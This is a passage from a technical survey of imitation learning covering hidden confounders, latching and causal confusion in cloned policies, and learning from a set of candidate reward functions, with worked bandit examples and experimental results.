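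The loss can be small even when the test fails. Kumor and colleagues drew 10,000 random models for each of several graphs and compared the expert's average reward with the clone's. In a graph where a later action could repair an earlier one, the average difference was 0.04% with the inputs their algorithm chose and 0.26% with all the observed variables. In a graph where imitation was impossible in the worst case, the average difference was 0.19%. The researchers deliberately constructed the examples in which a clone earns half the expert's reward.

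*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) supports the same conclusion with an experiment in a simulated maze. Its algorithm removes a misleading compass reading from the inputs. The robot's orientation is also hidden, so the full criterion is not met, but the learner still approximates the expert and reaches the goal in a medium-sized maze.

The criterion requires a correct graph, which the log does not supply, so an engineer has to know which hidden variables exist and what they influence.

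### When the hidden factor's distribution shifts

Sometimes the learner can see everything the expert saw, but the log omits part of it. A hospital might remove patients' details from its records for privacy, although a robot that later cares for patients can see how each one moves. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) study this problem in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*. Each episode has a context, such as the patient's disability, that the expert used and the log leaves out. The learner observes the context when it acts and can practise in the environment, but the mix of contexts there may differ from that in the log.

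Their simplest example has two doors, one of them marked. The prize is behind the marked door, but the learner isn't told this. The expert always opens the marked door. The log records that it opened the left door in 70% of episodes, but not where the mark was. If the learner knows that the mark was on the left in 70% of those episodes, it can tell that the expert wasn't always opening the unmarked door, since that would have meant opening the left door in only 30% of them. If the proportion may have shifted, the learner can't tell, because the mark might have been on the right in 70% of the episodes, with an expert who always opened the unmarked door. A learner that copied this second expert would earn nothing.

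Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that this problem arises whenever the context doesn't affect how states change and there are at least as many contexts as actions. There are then two policies that could both have produced the same log. Each is optimal under some reward function, but one earns the lowest possible return under the reward function for which the other is optimal. Without more information about the reward or the shift, the learner cannot tell them apart, even with an unlimited log.

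Imitation works better if the context affects how states change but not the reward. In a maze where the walls vary between episodes and the goal does not, a learner that reproduces how often the expert took each action in each state collects the same reward as the expert did in the recordings. Tennenholtz and colleagues conclude that such a policy is also optimal in the new environment. That seems to require the best achievable return to be the same in the recorded and new environments. If half the recorded mazes had no route to the goal and every new maze had one, a learner that reproduced the recorded frequencies would fail half the time even though a route always existed.

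They used a simulated recommender system to measure the effect of a shift in the distribution of users. The imitator learned from 100 expert episodes, from which they had removed 20 features of each user. With no shift, it reached an optimal score. Its score fell as the shift grew, and it learned a catastrophic policy when the distribution of users was the mirror image of the recorded one.

Access to the reward removes the impossibility. In the doors example, a learner that saw its score would need only a few attempts to find out what the mark means. Tennenholtz and colleagues' algorithm maximises the reward plus a bonus for resembling the expert, and reweights the recorded episodes so that their mix of contexts matches the current one as closely as possible. They prove that it converges to within ε of the optimum using on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples, whatever the shift. However, trial and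 error with the true reward can find a good policy without the expert's data, and the theorem doesn't show that the data make learning faster. The evidence for that comes from four simulated care tasks, in which a robot feeds, dresses, bathes or gives a drink to a patient. Learners that used the expert's data did better than those that used only the reward. Reweighting improved the results further in some tasks, particularly when the shift was large.

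### Using reward where the teacher cannot be copied

Weihs and colleagues also use the reward, but only in states where imitation can't work. Their method, ADVISOR, trains an auxiliary policy purely by imitation and measures how far it is from the teacher's policy in each state. If d is that distance (the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions), the imitation loss has weight

w = e^(−αd)

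and the loss from reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from reward, has weight 1 − w. The engineer chooses α.

In the opening example, the teacher gives one door a probability of 1 and the auxiliary policy gives it 1/4, so d = log 4. With α = 4, w is 1/256, so the learner trains almost entirely on reward. It can then discover that looking increases its reward. Once it has looked, the auxiliary policy can predict the teacher's door, d falls to zero, and the learner copies the teacher.

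Weihs and colleagues tested this on a harsher version of the door task. One door gives 1 point but needs a long code that the learner doesn't know. The other doors need no code, but one gives 2 points and each of the rest deducts 2, and only the teacher knows which is which. A clone picks at random among the doors without a code, so with four doors in total it averages −0.67 points. The best policy for a learner that can't tell those doors apart is to enter the code.

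In their experiments, the best imitation methods averaged a reward of −0.59. Reinforcement learning alone earned 0, since it had almost no chance of finding the code. Methods that combined the two in a fixed proportion or in sequence reached −0.17, partly because a learner that starts by imitating must unlearn the habit of opening the uncoded doors. ADVISOR earned 1, presumably because the teacher's labels gave it the code once it had learned from the reward to choose the coded door.

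The full comparison covered 13 tasks and 15 training methods. Weihs and colleagues designed some of the tasks to expose the problem, so the results from standard navigation tasks in simulated homes are more informative. When the agent had to reach a given position, ADVISOR succeeded in 88% of episodes, compared with 79% for reinforcement learning, 77% for imitation and 78% for a fixed mixture of the two. When it had to find a type of object, reinforcement learning succeeded in 32% of episodes, ADVISOR in 30% and imitation in only 14%. ADVISOR learned this task faster than reinforcement learning, succeeding in 23% of episodes after a tenth of the training, compared with 11%.

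### Changing the teacher

ADVISOR treats the teacher as fixed. When the teacher is a trained model, an engineer can instead train it to behave in ways the learner can copy. RAIL, the method of Mammadov and colleagues, does this by limiting the information the teacher can act on.

One neural network converts the teacher's observations into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the learner's. Training makes the two lists similar when they describe the same moment and dissimilar when they describe different moments, so they tend to keep only information available to both teacher and learner. A policy then learns from reward using the teacher's list, and at deployment it runs on the learner's list instead. In the example of the doors, the teacher would lose its knowledge of the prize and would have to learn for itself that looking helps.

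Mammadov and colleagues compared RAIL with other methods on four simulated tasks:

- *Corners:* the agent must reach one of the four corners of a grid, and only the teacher knows which.
- *TunnelVision:* the agent crosses a grid with obstacles. The teacher sees every neighbouring cell, while the learner sees only the three cells in front of it and has to turn to see the others.
- *CollectHealth:* the agent collects boxes in a room. The teacher knows where they are, and the learner has a camera.
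- *QuarterCheetah:* a simulated animal runs as fast as it can. The teacher knows the position and speed of every joint, and the learner sees half of a video image.

The comparison included two methods that let the teacher or the learner adapt. COSIL trains the learner on reward plus a bonus for agreeing with the teacher, and SITT penalises the teacher for actions the learner cannot easily copy. The table gives the learner's success rate in the first three tasks and its return in the last.

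| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% | −268 |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% | −484 |
| COSIL | 28% | 0% | 8% | −308 |
| SITT | 37% | 74% | 49% | 721 |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% | 1,824 |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% | 2,510 |

The teacher that cloning and DAgger copied succeeded every time in the first three tasks and scored 2,187 in the last. Corners resembles the four-doors example, and the clone's 24% success rate is about what guessing would give. In TunnelVision, the teacher can finish without turning, so its demonstrations don't teach the learner to turn. Labels from a better-informed expert can still be useful. In CollectHealth, DAgger tripled the clone's success rate, probably because many of the clone's errors came from reaching unfamiliar states and only some from the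 missing information.

A control experiment supports the explanation that missing information caused the failures. When the learners received the teacher's observations (or, in QuarterCheetah, the whole video image), cloning, DAgger, COSIL and SITT all matched their teachers in the first three tasks and came close in the fourth.

Mammadov and colleagues also checked what information RAIL's teacher still had. A separate network predicted the target corner from the teacher's list of numbers with 25.4% accuracy, where chance is 25%, although it predicted the agent's own position perfectly. However, when they let the reward signal adjust the networks that produce the lists, private information leaked back in. The teacher still succeeded every time in Corners, but the learner's success rate fell to 28%.

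RAIL's learner needs no reward, but the method requires one to train the teacher, along with paired recordings of what the teacher and learner see at the same moment. It also does not guarantee that the learner can reproduce the teacher's policy exactly. A learner with a memory can infer some hidden facts from the course of the episode, without a reward or a new teacher. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) develops this approach.

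An engineer can't retrain a human expert in this way but can restrict what the expert sees during recording. A driver who steers from the car's own camera feed has to slow down at a blind corner to see round it, so the log will contain the behaviour the learner needs.

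## Learners that treat their own past actions as the expert's

Remembering the episode so far can help a learner work out what the expert knew, but that episode also contains the learner's own actions. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, give the example of drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down in icy conditions, even if they can't see ice. In recordings of these drivers, a fast car is good evidence of a dry road. A clone that hasn't heard the forecast might set off fast by chance, treat its own speed as evidence that the road is dry, and keep going fast.

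*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this error self-delusion. In its simplest example, one box holds a prize, another holds a frog, and the expert always opens the one with the prize. A clone that can't tell the boxes apart picks one at random. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because the box chosen in the demonstrations always held it, but the correct probability is still 50%. In longer tasks, the usual symptom is that the learner keeps repeating an earlier action, which other researchers call latching or the copycat problem.

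### A bandit with a hidden correct arm

Ortega and colleagues also used a multi-armed bandit, a standard test problem in which a player repeatedly chooses which of several arms to pull. Swamy and colleagues studied a general version of it in their work on unobserved contexts. The same one of K arms is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which arm is correct and pulls it with probability 1 − e, and otherwise pulls one of the others at random. Each pull produces a signal, positive for the correct arm and negative for any other, but with probability q the signal is flipped. Pulling the correct arm earns 1 point. The learner sees the signals but not the points.

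A wrong pull does no lasting damage, so a learner with a memory could try every arm and settle on the one with the best signals. Whether it does so depends on how it forms its belief about the correct arm, c. Write aᵢ for the i-th pull and oᵢ for its signal. A learner that counts its own pulls as evidence uses

P(c | history) ∝ P(c) × product over i of [π_expert(aᵢ | c) × P(oᵢ | aᵢ, c)]

where ∝ means that the learner rescales the results to add up to 1. A learner that treats its pulls as interventions, meaning choices that carry no information about c, uses

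P(c | history) ∝ P(c) × product over i of P(oᵢ | aᵢ, c)

In both cases, the learner chooses its next arm by averaging the expert's policy over its beliefs. The only difference is the factor π_expert(aᵢ | c), the probability that an expert who knew c would have pulled arm aᵢ.

Cloning leads to the first formula because that formula predicts the logged pulls better. With K = 5 and e = 0.05, any two of the expert's pulls in an episode agree about 90% of the time, so a clone that ignored earlier pulls would have a higher log loss. The formula is wrong only once the clone chooses the pulls itself.

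Suppose the signal is wrong 30% of the time (q = 0.3) and every arm starts with a probability of 20%. The learner first pulls a wrong arm and gets a negative signal.

| | Own pull counts as evidence | Own pull is an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Weight for the pulled arm | 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285 | 0.3 |
| Weight for each other arm | 0.0125 × 0.7 = 0.00875 | 0.7 |
| Ratio of the two weights | about 33 | about 0.43 |
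| New belief in the pulled arm | 89% | 10% |

The first learner has just received evidence against its arm, yet its belief in that arm has grown 33-fold relative to each other arm. It has about an 85% chance of pulling the same arm again. After ten negative signals in a row, the odds would favour the wrong arm over any other arm by about 10¹⁵ to 1.

### When the learner recovers

Swamy and colleagues don't give a formula for when a learner escapes from a wrong arm, but we can derive a rough condition from their two beliefs. Take a learner that keeps pulling the same wrong arm, and follow the logarithm of the odds of that arm against the correct one. Each pull adds log[(1 − e)(K − 1)/e], whatever the signal. A negative signal subtracts log[(1 − q)/q] and a positive one adds the same amount. Since a wrong arm gives a negative signal with probability 1 − q, the signals subtract (1 − 2q) log[(1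 − q)/q] per pull on average. The mistaken belief therefore fades if

(1 − 2q) log[(1 − q)/q] > log[(1 − e)(K − 1)/e]

and otherwise grows without limit. In the example, the left side is 0.34 and the right side is 4.33. With the same expert, the learner would recover only if fewer than about 1.2% of signals were wrong. If the expert erred 40% of the time, the limit would rise to about 10%. An expert who never errs makes the right side infinite, so one pull fixes the learner's belief for good, as long as the signals are noisy. The condition is approximate because it ignores the learner's occasional pulls of other arms.

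A better expert therefore makes latching worse, because its actions reveal more about the hidden fact. Vuorio and colleagues likewise expect large delusions when the expert is deterministic and the environment is noisy, or when the hidden fact always affects the expert but affects the environment only in some places. The icy road is an example of the second case if drivers slow down for the whole journey but ice covers only a few stretches.

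Swamy and colleagues tested both formulas with five arms over a wide range of values for e and q, running 100 trials of 2,000 pulls at each setting. At settings where the learner that counted its own pulls failed, it picked an arm at random and stayed with it, so it succeeded in only 1/5 of episodes. A slight change in e or q could switch a learner between success and failure. The derived condition suggests this happens because the odds change exponentially with the number of pulls, so even a small average drift in one direction decides the outcome over 2,000 pulls. The learner that treated its pulls as interventions matched the expert everywhere except at q = 0.5, where the signals carry no information and a longer history doesn't help.

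With e = 0.05, a latched learner earns about 0.2 points per pull on average, while the expert earns 0.95. The loss is constant in the fixed-problem sense, and longer episodes don't reduce it either. A clone with no memory would pull arms at random and also average 0.2.

The learners in this experiment calculated their beliefs directly from the formulas. Vuorio and colleagues tested whether a trained network behaves the same way, using Ortega and colleagues' original settings of five arms, an expert who is right 60% of the time and a signal that is right 75% of the time. They trained a recurrent network, which has a memory, on a constant supply of new expert episodes. The network closely matched the first formula, both on the expert's episodes and when it acted for itself, and it did much worse than the expert.

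### What interaction guarantees

Swamy and colleagues generalise the bandit result in a theorem about the average imitation gap, the loss per decision as episodes grow longer. The theorem measures a learner's error at each step by how far its choices differ from the expert's on a set of scoring functions, such as possible value functions. It gives a different limit for each type of training:

- *Interactive imitation*, such as DAgger: the average gap is at most the recoverability parameter μ times the error that remains late in the episode, on histories the learner itself produces.
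- *Cloning*: the average gap is at most the sum of the errors at every step, on histories the expert produces.
- *Reward matching*, in which the learner practises until its episodes score like the expert's under every candidate reward function: the average gap is at most the difference in score that remains late in the episode.

A learner might have an error of 0.1 at each of the first ten steps and none after that. The interactive bound on its average gap is zero, while the cloning bound is 1 point per decision, more than the expert earns in the bandit.

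The average gap disappears only if the problem meets three conditions. First, the hidden context must be identifiable, meaning that a long enough history lets the learner calculate scores that at first depended on facts it couldn't see. Second, mistakes must be recoverable, because finding the right arm later would be useless if the first pull decided the reward for the whole episode. Third, the learner's set of policies must include one whose errors fade to zero as the history grows. The bandit meets all three if the learner never stops trying other arms, which the proof ensures by adding random pulls.

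The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that cloning always fails. To show that this bound can matter, Swamy and colleagues use a learner that walks along a cliff and steps off at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). Its error rate falls towards zero, but it has only a 1% chance of still being on the cliff after 99 steps. This example has no hidden context, so it concerns early mistakes in general. The bandit problem provides the evidence that latching itself causes lasting failure.

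They also tested cloning and DAgger on two simulated robots that had to run at a target speed that varied between episodes. The expert knew the target. In the HalfCheetah task, the learner saw only whether it was currently running too fast or too slowly. In the Ant task, it learned the target after 200 steps. Some learners saw only the current state, while others also saw the four previous states and actions.

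The extra history made cloning worse in both tasks but caused no such decline with DAgger. It also eventually helped DAgger predict the expert's actions more accurately in the states DAgger reached. DAgger had an advantage unrelated to latching, because it received expert labels for at least 180 episodes beyond the 25 demonstrations both methods started with. These extra labels don't affect the comparison between clones with and without history, but the clones with history also used a different type of network.

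Vuorio and colleagues again ruled out a shortage of data as the explanation, in three control tasks. In one, a spacecraft's left and right engine controls were sometimes swapped, and only the expert knew when. Clones with a memory did much worse than clones given the hidden facts, and DAgger nearly closed the gap in all three tasks.

### Text generated by a model

A language model also adds its own output to the history from which it predicts. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant assistant that guesses that the menu has cheeseburgers. A customer corrects it twice, and each time it agrees that the menu has tacos, but it returns to cheeseburgers when asked again. In text written by people, a statement about a menu usually comes from someone who has seen it, and the model gives its own guess the same weight as such a statement. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the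 rest of the text reveals the relevant facts, and larger when that text is ambiguous.

The conversation is invented, but Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured a related bias in Google's Gemma 2 models. They gave each model a record of random choices in a ten-armed bandit, ending with up to 100 repetitions of a single action. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even when that action's reward was low, compared with 14% for the 27-billion-parameter model. Schmied and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from supervised pre-training, but the larger model also learned by predicting text, so pre-training can't be the whole explanation.

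Choosing a target can cause the same error. Some systems learn from logs that include returns, and engineers then set a high return as the target to get the actions that accompany it. Suppose a safe ticket always earns 1 point, while a risky one earns 2 on lucky days and nothing on others. One day in ten is lucky, and the expert knows which days are lucky. Every return of 2 in the log comes from a risky ticket, so a model given a target of 2 always buys one. It averages 0.2 points, while the safe ticket would earn 1. Ortega and colleagues explain that setting the target is itself an action, so it gives no information about whether the day is lucky.

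### Causal confusion

A clone can also copy past actions when it sees everything the expert uses. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that sees the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. This clone predicts the driver's actions well but drives badly, whereas a clone with the dashboard hidden learns to watch for pedestrians.

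Suppose a driver makes 100 decisions and brakes for 20 of them in a row while a pedestrian crosses. A light shows whether the car braked at the previous decision. The rule "brake if the light is on" agrees with the driver 98 times and is wrong only when the braking starts and when it ends. But a car that follows this rule never brakes, because the light never comes on.

The cause differs from that of latching in the bandit. According to *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the learner in this setting observes all of the expert's inputs but doesn't know which ones cause the expert's actions. The rule "brake if there is a pedestrian" is right 100 times out of 100 and uses only what the camera shows. The problem is therefore realizable, and enough data and a good enough fit should in principle favour the correct rule. In the bandit, the expert's past pulls contain information found nowhere else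 in the log, so even a perfectly trained clone relies on them. The two problems overlap if the camera captures pedestrians poorly, because the light then provides extra information about what the driver saw.

De Haan and colleagues tested causal confusion by adding the previous action to the learner's inputs in two control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, it appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. Clones with this extra input either needed many more demonstrations to match clones without it or failed completely. In Pong, they predicted the expert's held-out actions more accurately but scored fewer points, so choosing between the two clones by validation error would have meant picking the worse one.

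They found the same pattern in another team's results from a realistic driving game. A clone that saw the car's past positions had a better validation score than one that didn't (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better), but it covered about half the distance and had roughly twice as many collisions. The collision counts varied widely between runs, and the results don't show whether the clone relied on an irrelevant input or lacked information that the expert had.

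### Remedies that use the expert or the environment

The most direct remedy for latching is to have the expert label histories that the learner produces. In Ortega and colleagues' version, the learner predicts the expert's action and then takes its own. The expert reveals what it would have done, the learner is trained on the log loss of its prediction, and the episode continues from the learner's action. In the bandit, the learner's random first pull is correct in only 1/5 of these episodes, so training on the labels doesn't lead it to treat that pull as evidence of the correct arm. The procedure resembles DAgger but has a different purpose. DAgger's advantage over cloning shrinks as the clone's predictions improve, but when there is a hidden context, Ortega and colleagues say the labels remain necessary however powerful the model and however much data it has.

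Vuorio and colleagues replace the expert's labels with practice in the environment. A policy without access to the hidden fact explores the environment, and a network learns to infer the fact from how the environment responds. Because this policy's actions contain no information about the fact, the network can't learn to rely on them. The network then estimates the hidden fact in each recorded expert episode, and a clone learns to act on these estimates. This method matched DAgger on two of the three control tasks and came close on the third. It assumes that the hidden fact stays the same throughout an episode, which would be false for a car that drives from a dry road onto an icy one.

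Reward matching has a theoretical guarantee but was less reliable in these experiments. Vuorio and colleagues tested GAIL, which rewards a learner for behaviour that a second network can't distinguish from the expert's. GAIL did better than cloning with the spacecraft but worse with the two simulated robots. It also failed to match the expert in the bandit, where a policy with no randomness can always maximise GAIL's reward even though the expert acts randomly.

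To address causal confusion, de Haan and colleagues train one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, then search for the subset that works best. With 30 inputs there are about a billion subsets, so the search estimates the effect of each input separately. It can score a subset by asking the expert what to do in selected states, or by running the policy and recording its total reward, which goes beyond cloning because it needs a reward signal.

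On two control tasks, running the policy for tens of episodes was enough to identify the right inputs. Asking the expert also worked on these tasks and needed far fewer labels than DAgger, but was ineffective on the Atari games. The method needs each input to describe a separate feature of the situation. When the researchers mixed the three inputs of a simple driving task, the return fell from −137 to −145 with the reward signal and from −140 to −165 with expert labels.

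In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) present an algorithm that requires only the ability to choose the state in which an episode starts. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the algorithm never hides an input that influences the expert, and they demonstrate it on two simple control tasks.

### Remedies that use only the log

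Preventing latching is harder without access to the expert or the environment, and Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem. If the learner's first pull differs from the recorded one, the log doesn't contain the signal it would have received. A similar episode can't reliably supply that signal, because it may have had a different correct arm. Swamy and colleagues argue that interaction is necessary to prevent latching. Vuorio and colleagues later proved that a log can be enough in principle, if it contains infinitely many endless episodes and the expert keeps trying every action in every state. In the bandit, an expert who errs 5% of the time eventually pulls every arm many times, so the log records how each one responds, while an expert who never errs pulls only the correct arm.

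Practical methods usually limit the clone's access to the past. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a driving system whose engineers hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats the previous action as a known source of confusion, so its method does not need to search through all possible inputs. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people looked to direct the clone towards the relevant parts of an image. These methods suit causal confusion, where the clone can do without the misleading input. But in the bandit, a clone that forgets its pulls cannot tell which arm produced which signal.

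Many roboticists avoid the problem by giving the policy only the current observation. *BPP* (2026) notes that most high-performing robot policies work this way, because adding earlier observations often makes performance worse. It adds that long histories contain other misleading patterns besides past actions. Policies that do use history can depend on it heavily. When *WorldToken* (2026) cut the history available to 50 trained policies from ten steps to one or two, every policy's success rate fell.

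Some recent policies have the opposite problem and rely too little on their past actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how well a small network could predict each action from the one before. Actions from older policies, trained to output a single best value, were more predictable than the expert's, as we would expect from copying. Actions from diffusion policies were far less predictable than the expert's. Torne and colleagues therefore trained diffusion policies to reproduce their past actions as well as predict future ones, which tripled the average success rate of policies given a long history.

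The advice to ignore past actions applies only when the hidden fact doesn't depend on what the learner does. If some demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a robot that has started left should treat its first step as evidence of a plan to go left, because that step did settle the plan. Ortega and colleagues likewise note that, in the example of the two boxes, the clone's certainty would be justified if opening a box caused the prize to be there.

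## Tasks with many correct answers

Passing an obstacle on the left is often as good as passing it on the right. A maths problem can have countless acceptable written solutions, but a student needs to write only one. Behavioural cloning trains a model to reproduce how often the expert chooses each option. This is more than the task requires, and Joshi and colleagues show that matching these frequencies can be impossible even when answering correctly is easy.

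In their setting, an episode consists of one question and one answer, and the whole text of an answer counts as a single action. In the simplest case, the expert always answers correctly. The log contains the expert's answers but no marks. The learner's return is its accuracy on new questions.

Suppose an exam asks division questions, such as one divided by two. The learner knows that the examiner follows one of three marking rules: decimals only (0.5), fractions only (1/2) or either form. It sees only the expert's answers, all of which got full marks.

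### A small set of policies or a small set of rewards

The guarantees for cloning need a limited set of candidate policies, Π, that contains the expert's. Joshi and colleagues adapt Foster and colleagues' bound to this setting. If the expert is always right, then with probability at least 1 − δ, maximum likelihood satisfies

accuracy of expert − accuracy of clone ≤ 6 log(2|Π|/δ) / n

With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 1%, the clone loses at most about 1.1 percentage points. This bound shrinks just as fast with more demonstrations when the expert chooses at random among correct answers, because the clone can misjudge how often the expert writes 1/2 instead of 2/4 and still answer correctly. If the expert is sometimes wrong, the bound is the square root of the same quantity, or about 11 points.

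The bound is weak if Π has to be very large. Suppose there are 100 questions and the fractions-only rule accepts ten fractions for each. An expert who always writes the same fraction for the same question could be following any of 10¹⁰⁰ policies, and an expert who varies its answers could be following infinitely many others. All these policies get full marks under that one rule. Joshi and colleagues therefore assume that the learner knows a small set of reward functions, 𝓡, that contains the true one. In the exam, 𝓡 has three members. They assume nothing about how the expert chooses among correct answers.

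If the expert is always right, this assumption is strictly weaker than assuming a small Π. An engineer can turn each policy in Π into a marking rule that accepts exactly the answers the policy might give, so the resulting 𝓡 is no larger than Π. A learner that scores 95% under the rule built from the expert's policy also scores at least 95% under the true reward, because everything the expert might write is correct. The conversion doesn't work in reverse, because one marking rule can correspond to 10¹⁰⁰ policies or more.

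In the extreme case, every answer to every question is correct, and a learner scores 100% without any demonstrations. Matching the expert's choices is still hard. With twice as many equally likely questions as demonstrations, at least half the questions are new to the learner. Joshi and colleagues prove that for every learner there is then an expert whose answer probabilities differ from the learner's by at least 1/4 on average. (The measure is total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common.)

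### Two ways for maximum likelihood to fail

An engineer who knows only 𝓡 could still use maximum likelihood, but would have to decide which policies to include. They could include every policy that is always correct under some rule in 𝓡, or just one policy per rule, the one that picks uniformly at random from the answers the rule accepts. Joshi and colleagues prove that both options can fail.

Theorem 1 of Joshi and colleagues covers the option of including every policy. Suppose the true rule accepts only fractions, the expert writes fractions, and 𝓡 also contains a rule that accepts either fractions or decimals. The log is consistent with both rules. A policy could write fractions for the questions in the log and decimals for all others. It belongs to the set because all its answers are correct under the either-form rule, and no other policy fits the log better. If the exam draws from 1,000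 equally likely questions and the log contains 100 demonstrations, this policy's accuracy is at most 10%. To keep the accuracy at or below a chosen level ε for n demonstrations, they use n/ε equally likely questions, rounded up.

The number of questions therefore has to grow with the log, so the worst case changes with the size of the log. Also, only some of the policies that maximise the likelihood fail, since a policy that writes fractions for every question fits the log equally well and is always right. The theorem doesn't determine which of these policies training would find, and a neural network that has seen only fractions will probably write a fraction next.

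Theorem 2 covers the option of one policy per rule, and its failure doesn't depend on ties or on new questions. Suppose the exam has a single question, which asks for a number equal to one half, and there are two possible rules:

- *Rule A* accepts 1/2 and nine decimals, from 0.5 to 0.500000000.
- *Rule B* accepts 1/2 and ten other fractions, from 2/4 to 11/22.

Rule B is the true rule, and the expert always writes 1/2, which is correct under both rules. The policy for rule A writes 1/2 with probability 1/10 and the policy for rule B with probability 1/11, so the likelihood of n demonstrations is (1/10)ⁿ under A's policy and (1/11)ⁿ under B's. A's policy always has the higher likelihood, by a factor of 1.1 after one demonstration and about 13,800 after 100. But nine out of ten of its answers are decimals, which are wrong under rule B, so its accuracy is 10% at every sample size.

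For a general ε, let s be 1/ε rounded up. Rule A then accepts s answers and rule B accepts s + 1, with one answer in common. The winner's accuracy is 1/s, which is at most ε and equals ε when 1/ε is a whole number. The question, the expert and the rules stay the same as the log grows, so the loss is constant in the fixed-problem sense.

This failure differs from the C_apx barrier, where log loss can choose a candidate that is further from the expert than necessary. Here, A's policy is closer to the expert's behaviour than the other policy, but gives fewer correct answers.

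The failure in the theorem is due more to the choice of candidates than to log loss. An ordinary clone, which can give any answer any probability, would learn to write 1/2 every time and score 100%. Even with one policy per rule, maximum likelihood retains a weak guarantee. With enough demonstrations, the fitted policy gives some correct answer a probability of at least 1/κ on nearly all questions, where κ is the largest number of answers that any rule accepts for a question. For essays, κ grows exponentially with length, so this guarantee is of very little use.

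### Learning by weighted vote

Joshi and colleagues propose an algorithm that works with 𝓡 directly. Each rule starts with a weight of 1, and the learner goes through the log one question at a time. It first chooses an answer of its own, the one with the greatest total weight of rules that accept it. It then sees the expert's answer and updates every rule's weight:

- *Zero* if the rule rejects the expert's answer.
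- *Keep* if the rule accepts both the expert's answer and the learner's.
- *Double* if the rule accepts the expert's answer but rejects the learner's.

The learner never finds out whether its own answer was correct.

In the exam with three rules, the first question is one divided by two. The answers 0.5 and 1/2 each have a total weight of 2. Suppose the learner breaks the tie by writing 0.5, and the expert then writes 1/2.

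| Marking rule | Accepts 0.5 | Accepts 1/2 | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decimals only | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| Either form | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Fractions only | No | Yes | 1 | 2 |

On the next question, a fraction has a total weight of 3 and a decimal has 1, so the learner writes a fraction. It keeps writing fractions, which are correct whether the true rule allows only fractions or either form. It therefore makes no further mistakes, even though it never identifies which rule is true.

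The number of mistakes can never exceed log₂|𝓡|. To see why, take any question and let Z be the total weight of the rules that accept only the learner's answer, K the weight of those that accept both answers, and D the weight of those that accept only the expert's. The learner chose the answer with the greatest weight, so K + Z ≥ K + D, and therefore D ≤ Z. After the update,

new total = K + 2D ≤ K + D + Z ≤ old total

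The total weight therefore never rises above its starting value, |𝓡|. The true rule's weight never drops to zero, because the expert is always right, and it doubles each time the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes it is 2^M, and since one rule can't weigh more than the total, 2^M ≤ |𝓡|. Hence

M ≤ log₂|𝓡|

With three rules, the learner makes at most one mistake, because log₂ 3 is about 1.58. With a million rules, it makes at most 19.

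A learner that eliminated rules in the same way but never doubled weights could make far more mistakes. It might repeatedly choose an answer that every surviving rule except the true one accepts, while each demonstration eliminates only one false rule. Joshi and colleagues show that the number of mistakes can then grow in proportion to |𝓡|. Doubling gives the true rule more weight each time the other rules outvote it.

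The algorithm keeps the n versions of the learner that it used on the n logged questions, and answers each new question with one picked at random. The mistake bound then implies an average error rate of at most log₂|𝓡|/n, or about 2% with a million rules and 1,000 demonstrations. Joshi and colleagues prove a bound of the same form, with larger constants, that holds with high probability for a single log. This bound doesn't depend on how many answers are possible or how many are correct, and it holds even if the expert picks the least helpful correct answers.

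The method resembles Syed and Schapire's game (see the next section), but uses each demonstration only once. Its basic form takes far too much computation because it stores a weight for every reward function in 𝓡, and a reward model with N 32-bit parameters can represent up to 2^(32N) functions. Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version as an open problem.

### Imperfect experts and several attempts

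If the expert sometimes makes mistakes, setting weights to zero is too harsh, because a single wrong demonstration would eliminate the true rule. Joshi and colleagues' general version makes smaller changes. With a step size of 1/2, for example, a rule's weight halves when it rejects the expert's answer and rises by half when it rejects the learner's. If the expert's accuracy falls short of the best possible by Δ, the learner's accuracy is below the expert's by at most of order

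√(Δ log|𝓡| / n) + log|𝓡| / n

If the expert is always right, Δ is zero and the learner needs on the order of 1/ε demonstrations to get within ε of the expert's accuracy. With a poor expert, it needs on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations.

Chakraborty and Ma (2026) prove in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* that a learner that gives one answer can't avoid the slower rate in general, but a learner that gives two can. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the expert gives the right one 52% of the time. A learner that guesses at random is right 50% of the time. To get within one percentage point of the expert, it has to work out which answer the expert favours. As with the coin-tossing expert, the frequency observed in 100 demonstrations is typically off by 5 points, which is enough to hide a preference this small. A learner that submits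 both answers always includes the right one, so it needs no demonstrations.

This comparison favours the learner because it counts the better of the learner's two answers but only one answer from the expert. It is relevant when the better answer can be identified, for example by a test suite for a program, a proof checker or a user choosing between drafts. In benchmarks, this kind of score is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

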